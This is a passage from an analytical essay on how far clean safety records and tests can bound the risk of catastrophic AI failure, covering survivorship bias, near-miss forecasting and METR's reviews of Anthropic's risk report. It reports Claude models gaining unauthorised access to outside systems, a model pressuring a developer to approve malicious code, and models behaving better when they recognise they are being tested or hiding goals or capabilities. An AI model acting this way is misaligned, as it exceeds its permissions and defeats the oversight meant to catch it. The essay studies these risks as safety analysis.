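Other evidence is broadly consistent with this. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million. The tightest limit is less certain because the highest published extinction rate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, is slightly above it. But even if the limit were ten times too low, the natural risk would be only about 0.1% a century.

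Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that the limit does not cover dangers that earlier people did not face, and they give nuclear war as an example. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, about 290 times the tightest natural limit. Two million years without a nuclear war are no evidence against this estimate, because nuclear weapons did not exist for nearly all of that time. The same applies to AI, because its relevant record is a few years long and the systems have changed greatly in that time.

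### Records that only survivors can examine

Anyone who looks back at human history will find that humanity survived, however dangerous that history was. A record without catastrophe may therefore reflect the fact that only survivors can check it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much survivorship could distort their result. They assumed that a species develops the ability to study its own past after a random wait. Suppose the wait would average a million years, but the extinction risk is so high that species last only 1,000 years on average. Nearly all of them die out before developing the ability. The few that develop it do so early, after about 1,000 years on average, so they would look back on a record much shorter than 200,000 years. In this model, correcting for survivorship raises the limit on the natural extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

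The correction can be much larger if the wait is nearly the same for every species. If it always took exactly 200,000 years, every species able to ask the question would find a record at least that long, so the record would provide no evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing evidently varied widely.

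The record on AI resembles a wait of fixed length, because the danger from AI does not change when people reach 2026, only whether they survive to reach it. If AI had already killed everyone, nobody would be left to assess it, so on one view survival so far is not evidence that the world is safer. Others reply that survival was still less likely in a dangerous world, and so counts as evidence like anything else. The disagreement matters only for catastrophes that leave no survivors. An AI disaster that killed a million people would have left billions of witnesses, so its absence is ordinary evidence.

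### Why the AI record counts for less than its length

Even when disasters leave witnesses, failures enter the record only if someone notices them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

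Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts involving internet access that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found no other incident as serious. This is reassuring, but models from the same family tend to make the same errors, so Claude may not be the best reviewer of its own behaviour.

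The failure rate also depends heavily on which transcripts one counts. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate about 2,600 times lower. The smaller set is more relevant to the risk of unauthorised access, because a model without an internet connection cannot break into an outside system. Adding millions of runs in which the failure was impossible lowers the measured rate but does not make the model safer.

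A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (October 2026) reported on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model pressured a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but only the first gives any reason to expect better behaviour outside the test.

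Each of these problems reduces the number of runs that really count. For a million clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate in actual use might change as follows:

| What is true of the million tests | Highest failure rate they allow |
|---|---|
| All the conditions of the rule hold | 3 in a million |
| Reviewers notice only 10% of failures | 30 in a million |
| 99% involved earlier models whose record does not carry over | 300 in a million |
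| The model recognises 99% as tests and never fails in those | 300 in a million |
| The situations that cause failures are 1,000 times as common in real use | 3,000 in a million |
| The model is not yet capable of the failure | No limit |

The problems can also combine. If the model recognises 99% of the tests and reviewers notice 10% of the failures in the rest, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3,000 in a million. If the model recognises every test that resembles a real chance to seize power, the million tests give no evidence on the most important question, which is whether it would take a real one.

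Changes in use can raise the failure rate even when the model stays the same. A company might first offer a model as a chatbot, then let it run code, and later give it control of a data centre. A mistake that once produced a bad paragraph could then shut down a hospital's computers. Each expansion also exposes the model to situations the tests didn't cover.

These problems are manageable for many ordinary purposes. If a company has checked 100,000 invoices processed by a model and found no serious errors, it can reasonably expect fewer than three serious errors per 100,000 from the same model on similar invoices. It can also check a fresh sample each month and correct any errors it finds, but neither is possible with a catastrophe.

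### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three treats a run that almost failed the same as one that was never close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from small samples by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that received a harmless answer might have received a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set, so developers can use a small test to estimate the largest probability in a much larger deployment.

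Suppose the worst query out of 100 has a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer, the worst out of 1,000 has a one-in-100-million chance, and the worst out of 10,000 has a one-in-10-million chance. The testers would almost certainly never see a harmful answer. But if the trend continued, the worst query out of 10 million would have a one-in-10,000 chance, and a user who sent it repeatedly might well get a harmful answer.

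The forecasts worked for several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. This method improves on counting failures and does not assume that every query carries the same risk. It still assumes that real queries resemble the test queries and that the trend continues beyond the test. A model that behaves differently when there are clear signs that nobody is watching would violate the first assumption. A new model would also need new measurements.

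Developers want to know what a rare failure would look like as well as how often it would occur. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of behaviours that a computer can recognise in text, such as profanity or a sudden change of language. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which is to sample from the model until genuine examples turn up and then train a copy of the model on them. For a behaviour that occurs once in a billion answers, this baseline would need a billion samples on average to find the first example. A plan to escape human control would be even harder to find, because it might extend over many conversations and match no known pattern.

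### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's case for the safety of its models relies partly on their record. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the models the company had on 15 July, including some it had not released. One of the report's main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning undiscovered dangerous goals that affect a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.

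Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims. One is that experience with its earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely in the current ones. If Anthropic had built twenty earlier models, none with hidden misalignment, and each model had the same independent chance of having it, the 95% upper limit on that chance for the next model would be 14%. That supports "unlikely" but not "very unlikely". This calculation also requires more than the record establishes, because failing to find hidden goals in a model does not show that it had none.

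The other three claims concern deliberately flawed training processes, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Together, the four could justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If models were good at recognising tests, that could undermine both the record of earlier models and the tests of the current ones. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had similarly warned that awareness of being tested might weaken the results of the alignment assessment.

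In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

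The review is also limited because METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

It makes sense that the case for safety relied mostly on limited capability. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its goals are, so an assessor who is sure of its limits doesn't need to understand its motives. Capabilities are also easier to test than motives, but a model might hide some of them, so Anthropic has to argue separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

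Safety that depends on a model being unable to cause a catastrophe ends when the model becomes capable enough. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail if it tried. The total risk is 0.1%. If a later model certainly has the capability and nothing else changes, the risk rises a hundredfold to 10%.

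An observer could not predict the increase from the clean record of the earlier period. While a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, the record will be clean whether its goals are good or dangerous. An observer who started with even odds between the two would still have even odds after a billion runs without catastrophe. Smaller incidents are more informative, since a model can reveal bad goals by breaking into a computer long before it could take over the world. But the absence of such incidents is evidence of good goals only if a model with bad goals would not have hidden them.

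In November, METR published a more thorough review of another part of the August report, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research. The review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If AI is starting to speed up its own development, its current limits may not last long.

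To replace the argument from limited capability, we would need good evidence about models' goals and whether safeguards would stop the models. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. METR's agreement that the risk was low applies to the models of 15 July and can't be converted into a monthly rate for the more capable models that follow.
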